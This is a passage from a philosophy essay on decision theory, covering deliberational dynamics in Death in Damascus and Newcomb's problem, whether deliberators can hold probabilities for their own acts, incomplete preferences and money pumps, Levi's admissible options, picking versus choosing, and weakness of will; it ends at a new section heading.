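Skyrms says that a rule for the last step "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an option only when that option is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such options. The rationale is that the agent expects to choose whichever option looks best when deliberation ends, and its current expected utilities are its best estimate of which option that will be.

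One rule of this kind is the Nash map, named after the mathematician John Nash. Let an option's excess be the amount by which its expected utility is above the status quo, or zero if it is not above it. Then:

new P(option) = (k × P(option) + excess of the option) / (k + sum of all the excesses)

The higher the constant k, the more cautiously the agent revises its probabilities at each step. Let k = 10. At the start, the status quo is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 4.84. Damascus has an excess of 5.8 − 4.84 = 0.96 and Aleppo has none, so the probability of going to Aleppo falls to (10 × 0.6) / (10 + 0.96), or about 0.547. Aleppo now looks a little safer, and the next change is smaller.

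| Round | Probability of going to Aleppo | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.580 | 4.20 | 5.80 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.538 | 4.62 | 5.38 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 4.80 | 5.20 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.512 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 5.00 |

The process settles at 0.5, where both cities are worth 5. Neither is better than the status quo, so the man has no reason to revise his probabilities further, a state called *deliberational equilibrium*.

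With k = 10, the man approaches the equilibrium from one side, although the story suggests that he would swing between the two cities. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that rules which seek the good always reach an equilibrium in this problem if the agent revises continuously, but may oscillate if the agent revises in separate steps. With k = 1, for example, the man's probability of going to Aleppo falls from 0.6 to 0.31, jumps to 0.78, and eventually alternates between about 0.15 and 0.85. Whether he settles therefore depends on how strongly he reacts to each calculation, as well as on his beliefs and utilities.

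Now suppose again that the journey reduces the value of going to Aleppo by 1. The cities are equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo, q, satisfies 10(1 − q) − 1 = 10q, which gives q = 0.45. If p is the probability that the man goes to Aleppo, then q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so p = 0.4375. With k = 10 the process settles there, and each city is worth 4.5. The man is slightly less likely to travel than before, so Death is less likely to be in Aleppo, and the added safety exactly offsets the loss from the journey.

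Schwarz likes this picture but has doubts about the rule for revising probabilities. It isn't obvious why finding that an option is better should make an agent very slightly more confident of choosing it. If a problem has several equilibria, the starting point can also determine which one the agent reaches. In the problem with the two boxes, for example, someone who starts out almost certain that he will open neither ends up with his cent.

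### What an equilibrium of indecision tells the agent to do

At 0.5 the man thinks the two cities equally good, but he still has to be somewhere tomorrow.

Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that nobody who decides rationally can foresee regretting the decision. A man who firmly decides on Aleppo can foresee regret, because once he has decided he will think Damascus safer. Armendt explains that Arntzenius therefore requires rational agents to be in equilibrium whenever they decide. They need not reach it step by step, because Arntzenius uses the steps only to show that an equilibrium exists. He also treats acting on probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 as a *mixed act*, a probabilistic mixture of going and staying. Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many such cases this solution relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly.

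The philosopher James Joyce gives a different reason for deliberating until equilibrium. He thinks agents should use all the relevant information freely available to them before they decide. As long as the man's inclination is still changing, it gives him new information about Death's book. He has used all of it only when he reaches equilibrium, and he may then pick either city.

Armendt denies that equilibrium has any special authority. Causal expected utility applies at every moment of deliberation, and the rational act is the one that is best given the agent's beliefs when deliberation ends. If the man has to decide while his probability of going to Aleppo is 0.6, he should stay in Damascus. Joyce can accept this if further deliberation would have had a downside for the man. Otherwise, Joyce thinks the man should have kept deliberating.

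Armendt uses this view to answer a well-known objection to causal decision theory from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and thinks she would hit, so shooting has the higher expected utility. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Egan says that causal decision theory wrongly favours shooting. Armendt replies that it does so only on her initial beliefs. Once she is inclined to shoot, she should think that she probably has the lesion and would miss, and causal decision theory then favours not shooting. Egan's readers stop after this one step of deliberation. If they took another, they would notice that someone inclined not to shoot probably lacks the lesion and would hit.

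This answers the charge that causal decision theorists must recommend shooting, but the advice to Mary now depends on when she stops thinking. Armendt accepts that consequence and thinks the disagreement matters little in practice, since people who recognise this kind of problem can see where deliberation would end and pick an option without going through it. All three philosophers can endorse that shortcut. Without it, their advice would be hard to follow, because the equilibrium is difficult to calculate in all but the simplest cases.

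However, the man can pick and remain in equilibrium only if he cannot predict how he will break the tie. Suppose he knows that he always breaks ties by staying where he is. Then he can no longer give Aleppo a probability of 0.5. He should be almost certain that he will stay, and this makes Aleppo look much safer.

Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) treats indecision as a state of mind that can cause an act, much as a decision can. From the agent's point of view, which act results is a matter of chance, and the chances match the agent's inclinations. This explains how the man can end up in a particular city when his inclination towards each is 0.5. But Death may be able to predict acts that come from indecision too. If Death is right 90 per cent of the time even about these, remaining undecided gives the man a 0.1 chance of survival and is worth 1, rather than the 5 in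 the table. While undecided, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so deciding on either one seems to be worth 5. Indecision is therefore no longer stable, and neither city is ratifiable.

In a sharper version, Death always correctly predicts acts that result from indecision, but correctly predicts straightforward decisions only 60 per cent of the time. The man would surely do better to choose a city and have a 40 per cent chance of living, although he will then think that the other city would have given him a 60 per cent chance. Schwarz is unsure whether every choice in such cases is irrational, whether decision theory does not apply to them, or whether it needs a further rule for problems without an equilibrium.

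In 2014 Schwarz had been tempted to count indecision as one of the agent's options. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected, in a comment on the later piece, that this leads to a contradiction. If Death never errs and can foresee how indecision ends, being undecided means certain death, so Skyrms's procedure gives that option a probability of zero. But the same procedure gives each city a probability of one half, which is a state of indecision, so the agent both must and must not be undecided. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but still thinks that deliberation can rightly end in it, provided the model accounts for the disadvantages of being undecided.

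Skyrms's dynamics therefore describes how the man's beliefs about his choice develop, but a modeller who also wants to predict the act has to add an account of how indecision leads to action. Even if the man thinks he is equally likely to go to each city, he might have a habit of breaking ties, which he has never noticed, that makes one city more likely.

### Whether deliberation can reconcile the two theories

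The best-known conflict between causal and evidential decision theory is *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the predictor is right nine times in ten. Taking one box then has an evidential expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both has 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000. On the causal calculation, taking both boxes is better by 1,000, because you get the extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

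The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a thoughtful evidentialist would also take both boxes. Something about the agent must have both allowed the prediction and led to the choice. If the agent is rational, this common cause can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires. So once she knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further information about the prediction. Eells called this self-knowledge a *metatickle*, after an imagined tickle in the finger from which you could tell whether the million was there. Given the metatickle, the million is just as likely if she takes one box as if she takes two, so the evidential and causal calculations give the same answer.

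Eells did not explain how the agent acquires this self-knowledge. When Skyrms modelled the process, he found that it might stop too early. He assumed that an act gives the agent less and less evidence about the prediction as she becomes certain of what she will do. Suppose she starts out undecided. Taking one box looks far better, so she leans towards it. As she does, the difference between the two conditional probabilities of finding the million shrinks. When it falls to 0.001, taking one box and taking both have the same evidential expected utility, because a 0.001 difference in the chance of a million is worth 1,000. She stops there, almost certain that she will take one box.

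Huttegger objects to the assumption that the agent learns about herself only by becoming more certain of her choice. While the prediction still seems to depend on her act, she has more to find out about her own attitudes, even if the options are tied. His model therefore has two processes running at once:

- The agent shifts probability towards whichever act has the higher evidential expected utility.
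- The two conditional probabilities of finding the million move towards each other, whatever the agent currently expects to do.

The second process continues when the first pauses. Once the difference between the conditional probabilities drops below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and from then on she moves towards certainty that she will take both. This happens from almost any starting point, whatever the relative speeds of the two processes, as long as deliberation makes her act and the prediction independent, or very nearly so.

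That condition may not hold. The predictor might know something about how the agent chooses that she can't discover by thinking about her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger says that an agent acts with *integrity* when her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. The reconciliation works for agents who believe that they act with integrity. David Lewis had objected to Eells that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational and do not fully know their own minds. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. This is a fair answer if we want to know which theory gives better advice, but a modeller of actual deliberation can't assume that people know their own minds so well.

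*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's model to the version of Gibbard and Harper's problem in which survival adds 10 to the agent's utility and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays in Damascus, and y the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she goes there. Staying is worth 10x and going is worth 10(1 − y) − 1 = 9 − 10y. The two are equal when x + y = 0.9.

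Khan then supposes that x and y approach each other at the same rate, since the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum therefore stays constant and never crosses 0.9. If Death is right 90 per cent of the time in both cities, x starts at 0.1 and y at 0.9, a sum of 1. Staying is better at the start, by 1 to 0, and still better when both probabilities have reached 0.5, by 5 to 4. The deliberating evidentialist becomes certain that she will stay, while the causal deliberator settles at a 0.4375 probability of going. If x and y add up to less than 0.9, the evidentialist becomes certain that she will go. The theories agree only if x and y change at different rates and the agent's act probability reaches exactly the right value at the right time, which Khan calls forced.

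In Huttegger's model, the evidentialist also ends up certain that she will stay, yet gives Death only a 50 per cent chance of being in Damascus. This is odd, because she began by thinking that Death is right about people who stay nine times in ten. A similar oddity does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better however likely the million is, but in Damascus the choice depends on where Death is likely to be. It therefore matters much more here whether self-knowledge really makes the act uninformative, as the model assumes.

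### Whether a deliberator can have act probabilities

Skyrms's calculation began with the man assigning a probability of 0.6 to his own choice of Aleppo. Some philosophers think that nobody can have such a probability while deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it would be absurd to assign probabilities to things one can bring about as one pleases, and that these probabilities would not help one choose. Isaac Levi summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

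Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, assumes that a person's probabilities should match the bets she thinks fair. Suppose Mira prefers the museum, and someone offers her a ticket that is worth 10 to her if she signs with the museum and nothing otherwise. She can buy the ticket and then sign, so she should be willing to pay anything up to 10. If her betting rate measures her probability, she must be certain that she will choose the museum. But she can't regard the start-up as an option if she is certain she won't choose it. The same goes for every option she thinks worse than the best, so her only options would be those it is rational to choose, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her options while she is choosing between them.

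If Levi is right, modellers must give up more than Skyrms's dynamics. He thinks both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's evidential theory depend on probabilities for acts, at least where the two conflict. He would keep only theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that the agent takes it. Under such a theory, the man in Damascus stays if the journey has any disadvantage, whatever he expects to do.

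The argument depends on treating betting rates as probabilities, and Rabinowicz (2002) disputes it on that point in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* In a passage quoted by Liu and Price (2019) in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he says that if offering a bet would change how likely an event is, the bet no longer measures the probability, but this doesn't mean that there was no probability to measure. He also argues that being willing to buy the ticket and sign is different from being willing to buy the ticket alone. Someone who is unsure whether she will sign may have good reason not to pay for the ticket.

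Levi replies that Mira has no room for this doubt, since both buying and signing are up to her. If signing is not up to her, she may bet on it like anyone else, but then she is not deliberating. Levi seems right about what she should pay for the ticket. But this supports Rabinowicz's other point, because the price shows only which job she prefers, and before the offer she may have been far from certain what she would do. Levi accepts that his conclusion holds only if probabilities are meant to guide bets and calculations of expected utility. He says people can have other degrees of confidence about their acts, but these play no part in deliberation.

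In Damascus, however, the man's probabilities for his own choices do seem to play a part. His probability of going to Aleppo affects how likely he thinks Death is to be there, and so the value of going to each city. He treats his inclination as evidence about the book, as he might treat a glimpse of the page. This differs from reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should", which Joyce warns is always a mistake.

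Joyce also thinks that act probabilities help to explain how deliberation leads to action. On his account, an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she becomes certain, she has decided. Because these beliefs are self-fulfilling, while deliberating she may ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce calls this freedom *evidential autonomy*. For example, if Mira has turned down every risky job she has been offered, she need not conclude that she will turn down this one.

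Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. In Frank Ramsey's theory, to have a degree of belief is to be disposed to choose some gambles over others. Liu and Price compare the theory to a row of switches that an agent can set as she likes, where the settings reveal her beliefs about everything else. No further switch could reveal how confident she is about one of the settings, because a bet on that setting would be an extra reward for choosing it. So a Ramseyan agent has no probabilities for her own acts at the moment of choice. What Joyce calls a growing belief that she will choose the museum, Ramsey would call a growing intention to choose it. On both accounts, she does not arrive at it by weighing evidence about herself.

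One can also extend Ramsey's theory to include act probabilities. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant that predicts what he will do. They note that if we count its forecasts as part of his state of mind, he has probabilities for his acts after all. Whether deliberation excludes prediction therefore depends partly on what we count as the agent and what we call a belief.

Alan Hájek, who thinks that deliberation is compatible with prediction, raised several objections in 2016 to the idea that an agent's probabilities disappear when she starts to deliberate:

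- The gap would spread. If a man believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq, he could have no probability for her worrying while he decides between Iraq and Italy.
- The probabilities would vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, and neither change would follow the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence.
- The agent usually has better evidence about her choice than onlookers do, so it would be strange if they could assign it a probability and she could not.

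Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but she has not yet arrived at a new figure. Anyone who takes time to revise a belief has such a gap, which also affects whatever else depends on that belief.

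This shows that gaps are harmless, but not that deliberation has to produce them. For that, Liu and Price rely on what philosophers call *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not about your state of mind. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, they argue that the same is true of action, so that when you are deciding, you answer the question "What am I going to do?" by considering what there is most reason to do. They imagine the owner of a guest house who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is making up his mind, he can only hear the second question as a repetition of the first. An onlooker could answer it by considering the guest's habits, but the guest can't do so without ceasing to treat the matter as his to decide. Liu and Price answer Hájek's point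 about better evidence in the same way. The guest does have a special way of knowing what he will do, which is to decide, but he can't use it while also predicting his choice as an onlooker would.

The argument is convincing about toast, since the guest's inclination to order it is no evidence of how good it will be. It is less convincing about Damascus, where the man can't set his inclination aside and consider only the merits of the two cities, because his inclination is part of his evidence about which of them is safe. Liu and Price do allow an agent to have a probability that results from earlier, tentative deliberation. We could therefore read the man's 0.6 as a record of how close he was to deciding on Aleppo at the end of the last round. In the next round he can use that record as evidence about Death's book without forecasting how the round will end.

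On this reading, a modeller should not set the man's act probability by studying his past behaviour, as an onlooker would. But suppose the man remembers that he has always run from danger. If Joyce is right, he may ignore this when he considers what he will do now. He should still use it to judge what is written in the book, because Death may have relied on the same fact weeks ago. In the calculation above, the probability of each entry depends only on the man's act probabilities, so the modeller would have to add this evidence separately.

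## Modelling choice when no option comes out best

The man in Damascus could not settle because leaning towards either city made the other look safer. Mira's leanings don't affect what the jobs are worth, but she may still think about them for weeks without finding either best. Suppose she has ruled out staying put and must answer the museum and the start-up by Friday. If she signs with the museum, she could be in any of four situations, each needing a different model.

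| Situation | What is true of Mira | Effect of a slightly higher museum salary |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | She ranks the two jobs as exactly equal | The museum comes first |
| Incomplete preference | She prefers neither job and does not rank them as equal | She may still have no ranking |
| Unresolved conflict of values | The museum is better for her security and the start-up for her ambition, and she has not settled how much each matters | The conflict remains |
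| Choice against her own judgement | She judges the start-up better but signs with the museum | She may still judge the start-up better |

Preferences can be incomplete for reasons other than a conflict of values. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) use Sen's distinction between *tentative* incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and *assertive* incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict. A week's trial at the museum might resolve Mira's incompleteness if it is tentative, but if it is assertive, she could know everything about both jobs and still be unable to rank them.

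### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomplete preference look alike from outside, since in both cases Mira might take either job. A modeller can tell them apart by improving one job a little. Suppose the museum raises its offer by an amount that she notices and welcomes. If she had been indifferent, the raise would tip the balance:

museum with raise ≻ museum, and museum ~ start-up, so museum with raise ≻ start-up

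If she still can't rank the jobs after a small change to one of them, she was not indifferent before. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such incompleteness in preferences a *preferential gap* and distinguishes it from indifference by its resistance to small changes. He argues that without this resistance, the distinction would make no practical difference.

However, the test assumes transitivity, which the preferences of the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar violate. Suppose she can taste a difference of 100 grains but not of 99. She is indifferent between cups with 500 and 501 grains. If we take 100 grains out of the second cup, she likes it better than before but still can't tell it from the first. She fails the test although she ranks every pair. The cups are too similar for her to tell apart, while Mira's two jobs are very different, so a modeller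 should also look at how much the options differ.

One can also remove incompleteness by definition. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage discussed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness and decided to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete as long as nobody prefers each of two things to the other. But in Mira's case it is not transitive. She does not prefer the museum with the raise to the start-up, or the start-up to the museum without the raise, but she does prefer the museum with the raise to the museum without it.

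### The dean's three contracts

Why should anyone's preferences be complete or transitive in the first place? The best-known argument uses a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson's example is set in 1955, when a dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
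- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige is worth $500 to her. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with A, pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same exchanges.

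A candidate who knows there will be exactly three offers can avoid this. She can foresee that she would pay to exchange B for A at the last offer, so accepting B at the second would mean ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C.

Foresight does not help her if the dean changes the offers. Suppose he makes the following three in order, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

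1. She pays $20 and keeps A.
2. She exchanges A for B.
3. She exchanges A for C.

If she reached the last offer, she would accept it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. So refusing to pay at the start would leave her with B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

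Gustafsson assumes that whether someone is rational can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force her to give up money for nothing in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean.

### Mandler's dilemma

The money pump argument supports transitivity, while theorists usually defend completeness by pointing out that people have to choose in the end. Michael Mandler argued in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that the two defences are incompatible. Yasgur (2011) sets out the steps of Mandler's argument in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*.

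We can defend completeness by putting the agent in a position where failing to choose would be much worse than either option. If Mira will lose both offers unless she signs one by Friday, she will sign one. If preferring a job means choosing it, she has a preference, and the same method would produce a preference between any two options. But she may sign without judging that job to be better than the other.

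The money pump argument for transitivity works if preferences are instead judgements about what is better. The candidate pays $20 because she thinks the next contract is better for her. Someone who chose it only because she had to choose something would have no reason to pay for it. The argument for completeness works if preferences are choices, so neither meaning supports both conditions. Yasgur goes further and denies that rationality requires completeness.

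Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, gives the agent two relations: one for her choices, which is complete but may be intransitive, and one for her tastes, which is transitive but may be incomplete. This suits anyone modelling deliberation, who already has reason to record what Mira judges separately from what she signs.

### Trading through a gap

If Mira's choices can be intransitive, it seems someone could exploit her. Suppose she holds the museum offer, A. She can exchange it for the start-up, B, and later exchange B for A−, the museum job at a slightly lower salary. She prefers A to A− but can't rank B against either. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may accept B. She also doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may then accept A− and end up with a worse version of the job she started with.

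Nothing forces her to do this, and Gustafsson argues that she should see the danger and keep A. Accepting B might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A. But if she is this cautious, a cleverer exploiter can still be certain of taking her money. Suppose he makes the four offers below in order and stops when she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps the museum job at full pay. The pay cuts are small enough that she can never rank the start-up against the museum.

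| Offer | If she accepts, she gets | If she refuses, she may end up with | What a cautious person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Museum, small pay cut | Museum with a larger cut, or the start-up | Accepts |
| 2 | Museum, larger pay cut | The start-up | Either |
| 3 | Start-up, full pay | Museum at full pay, or the start-up with a cut | Accepts |
| 4 | Start-up, small pay cut | Museum at full pay | Either |

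The reasoning runs from the bottom row upwards. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse it. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the start-up at lower pay, and could not get her anything she prefers to the start-up at full pay, so she accepts offer 3. By similar reasoning she accepts offer 1, and takes a pay cut that she could have avoided by refusing every offer.

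Elliott Thornley suggests a solution in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility. Under his rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, Mira therefore refuses A− and keeps B. In the series of four offers, she can't accept offer 2 after refusing offer 1, or offer 4 after refusing offer 3. She can then end up only with the museum or the start-up at full pay, so she has no reason to accept the pay cut in offer 1.

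If her strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes her take the worse of two options. When it forbids an option because she has turned down something better, it also forbids everything worse than that option. It only restricts what she may take when she has no preference.

The drawback is that her choices now depend on her past. A friend with the same judgements who held the start-up offer from the beginning may exchange it for A−, but Mira may not, although they face the same two jobs. Gustafsson thinks that only the options still open should guide a choice, and that A, which she gave up, is a sunk cost. A defender of the rule can reply that her judgements about the jobs still open don't favour either, so her past doesn't override them. I see no fault in this dependence on the past beyond the inconvenience, mainly for the modeller.

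To predict her choice, he now needs to know what she has turned down as well as her options and her ranking. If he sees her refuse A− without knowing her history, he will wrongly conclude that she prefers B to it. The rule also needs an exception, because she should presumably take A− if the start-up collapses and A− is the only job left.

A simpler rule, from John Wentworth, is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. It protects Mira from ending up with A−, but Thornley points out in a comment on *Why Not Subagents* that it can make her miss an improvement. If the only way to a better-paid museum job is to accept the start-up and then exchange it, she never gets the better-paid job. To avoid both mistakes, she has to look ahead and compare whole series of trades.

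Gaps cause a different problem when the options are gambles. Suppose someone likes apples and oranges, but can't say whether gaining three apples and losing an orange would be better than no trade, or whether gaining three oranges and losing an apple would be. The usual model gives her a set of utility functions and counts one option as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Let each function give apples a weight w and oranges a weight 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8:

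- Three apples for an orange: 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1, which runs from −0.2 to 2.2
- Three oranges for an apple: 3(1 − w) − w = 3 − 4w, which also runs from −0.2 to 2.2
- A coin toss between the two trades: ½(4w − 1) + ½(3 − 4w) = 1, whatever w is

So she prefers the coin toss to no trade, although she prefers neither of its possible results to no trade. This violates what *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls Negative Dominance, the condition that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this condition conflicts with independence when incomplete preferences cover a rich enough range of options. A modeller who allows such preferences therefore has to give up one of the two conditions.

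### Levi's admissible options

Even if Mira avoids losses, she still has to choose between the two jobs. Isaac Levi, who denied that deliberators can assign probabilities to their own acts, gave an account of such cases in *Hard Choices* (1986). He thinks a rational person may have to act before she has resolved her doubts or conflicts, when she still hasn't ruled out several ways of evaluating her options. An option is *admissible* if it comes out best on at least one of these ways of evaluating them.

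Suppose Mira can say only that the start-up's chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.6. On her earlier utilities, the start-up is worth between 52 and 68, the museum 60 and her present job 45. The start-up is best at the top of the range and the museum at the bottom, so both are admissible. Her present job is never best, so it is inadmissible. To decide between the admissible options, she may use a second-tier criterion, such as taking the one with the better worst outcome. The start-up's worst outcome is worth 20 and the museum's is worth 60, so she chooses the museum.

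Levi does not count this as a preference for the museum. The criterion applies only when her values and beliefs do not pick out an option. If the modeller reads her signature as a final preference, he may conclude that she gives the start-up a low chance of success or cares more about safety than she does.

Admissibility is stricter than merely not being worse than anything else. Levi discusses an office manager who needs a secretary to type and take shorthand, and hasn't settled how much each skill matters. Say the candidates have the following scores:

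| Candidate | Typing | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | 100 | 90 |
| Dolly | 90 | 100 |
| Lilly | 91 | 91 |

Nobody beats Lilly on both skills. But whatever weights the manager gives the skills, Jane or Dolly has a weighted average of at least 95, so Lilly is never best and is therefore not admissible.

Suppose Dolly had not applied. Lilly would beat Jane if typing counted for less than a tenth of the total, so both would be admissible. If the manager's second-tier criterion is to take the candidate whose weaker score is higher, he hires Lilly. When Dolly applies, Lilly is no longer admissible and he may hire Jane. These choices violate context independence and the weak axiom, although he follows the same procedure both times. A modeller who knew only his choices might think him inconsistent or look for some feature of Dolly that changed his view of Lilly.

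### Picking and choosing

Second-tier criteria can also fail to settle a choice. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser consider a shopper who wants a tin of soup and has no reason to take one of several identical tins rather than another. They say that she *picks* a tin, and reserve the word "choose" for selections based on a preference. Even if she tossed a coin, she would still have to pick which tin heads stands for.

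Picking is a good model of what people do when they are indifferent, but it fits Mira less well because she has plenty of reasons for each job and probably wouldn't call her signature arbitrary. Holton (2006), in *The Act of Choice*, offers an account of choices like hers. He thinks that choosing is an act that people's prior beliefs and desires do not determine, and that someone who has asked herself what to do usually has to choose before she acts. People need this ability because they often can't judge which option is best. They may be indifferent or find the options incomparable, but most often they lack the time or resources to work it out.

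Holton denies that such choices are usually random. In one of his examples, a fire officer is fighting what looks like a minor fire when he feels that he must get his crew out of the house. He can't say why, but he orders them to leave, and soon after, the house collapses. People can draw on skills and information they can't put into words, and in these cases the judgement about what was best often comes after the choice.

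This reverses the order a modeller usually assumes, in which the ranking comes first and the act follows. If he asks Mira on Saturday which job she prefers and she answers "the museum", she may say so because she has already signed. This is another reason to ask before she signs, and to let her say that she doesn't know.

One objection to Holton is that picking between options that seem equally good should be as easy as throwing dice, yet hard choices take effort. The officer's case is also not much like picking, since he followed a strong feeling in favour of leaving.

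A more recent proposal is that the effort lies in deciding to stop deliberating. While Mira compares the jobs, she also monitors whether it is worth comparing them any longer. She weighs the value of becoming less uncertain against the time and attention it would take. The merits of the jobs affect this second comparison only through how uncertain she is. When further comparison is no longer worth the time and attention, she stops comparing and decides, although she is still uncertain. Stopping feels hard because she knows she may be making a mistake.

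On this account she accepts a smaller margin of victory, rather than pushing herself towards either job. A cross-Channel swimming relay between Oxford and Cambridge is similar. Its rules treat any difference under two minutes as a dead heat, because the timing is imprecise, and the 2014 race ended in one. If the required margin had been smaller, Cambridge would have won with the same times.

The proposal explains well how people end deliberation when one option is slightly ahead and they are unsure of it. It is less helpful for someone with a true gap in their preferences. If neither job is even slightly ahead, accepting a smaller margin won't produce a winner, and Mira still has to pick or use something like Levi's second-tier criteria.

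### Whether the strongest motive decides

Some philosophers think there is no separate act of choice to explain. The agent weighs her motives and finds herself with an intention that reflects the strongest one. Galen Strawson calls most decisions a "distinctively rational reflex", which people mistake for something they do. On this view, Mira only thinks she is picking. Her intention came from a slightly stronger motive she hasn't noticed, perhaps prompted by the friendlier letter from the museum.

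Shepherd (2014) rejects this view in *Deciding as Intentional Action* but gives an argument for it. When someone acts intentionally, an intention normally guides the movement. A basketball player who intends to make a hook shot knows what a successful hook shot looks like. But before Mira decides, she intends only to decide what to do, and that intention can't guide her towards the museum rather than the start-up. If she already intended to decide on the museum, she would have no decision left to make. So it is unclear how she could control what she decides.

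Shepherd answers that the chooser exercises control through skilled deliberation and through what she attends to. Deliberating can change her motives, as Dietrich and List's model allows. Picturing a day at the start-up, for example, may bring up hopes or worries that were not affecting her before. Which motive is strongest at the end then depends partly on what she chose to think about and when she stopped. A defender of the strongest-motive view can reply that earlier motives determined those choices too. The disagreement is then about free will, and a modeller doesn't need to settle it.

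He needs to know whether the view gives him a ranking. If "strongest" means whichever motive won, the view is as empty as the law that people do what they last prefer. If motives have fixed strengths that he can measure separately, the view predicts that as he improves the start-up bit by bit, Mira will switch to it at one definite point and keep choosing it from then on. If she goes back and forth over a wide range of salaries, her motives may still determine each choice, but their strengths must be fluctuating. The strongest motive at a given moment would then explain her choice at that moment, but it wouldn't amount to a stable preference.

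### Weakness of will

The view that motives determine choice makes it easy to explain how someone might act against her own judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*, since the motive that prevails need not be the one she thinks best. Some philosophers, such as R. M. Hare, deny that anyone can intentionally act against her judgement about what is best to do. For them, signing with the museum would show that Mira did not really judge the start-up better.

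Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, though many philosophers equate the two. As Ginet explains in a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton starts from *resolutions*, intentions that people form to withstand temptations they expect. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the temptation it was meant to withstand.

Suppose Mira expected to be frightened on the last evening and resolved beforehand to sign with the start-up anyway. There are two ways she might fail:

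- The fright changes her judgement, and she signs with the museum because she now thinks it is better. She shows weakness of will but not akrasia.
- She still thinks the start-up is better as she signs with the museum. She shows both.

Holton thinks that ordinary temptation usually works by changing people's judgement, and that addiction often makes them act against it. If he is right, a modeller who asks for Mira's ranking only when she signs will miss most weakness of will, because her ranking will agree with her choice. The modeller also needs to ask earlier and find out whether she had made a resolution.

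He also has to decide whether giving up the resolution was unreasonable. Holton judges this by the habits that serve people well in general. People usually do well not to reopen a resolution unless they have learned something new, so if Mira heard nothing new about either job that evening, she should have kept hers. If she heard that the start-up had lost its largest customer, reconsidering would have been reasonable and would not count as weakness of will. None of this applies if she had a gap and no resolution, because then she was not committed to signing for either job.

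### Letting people defer

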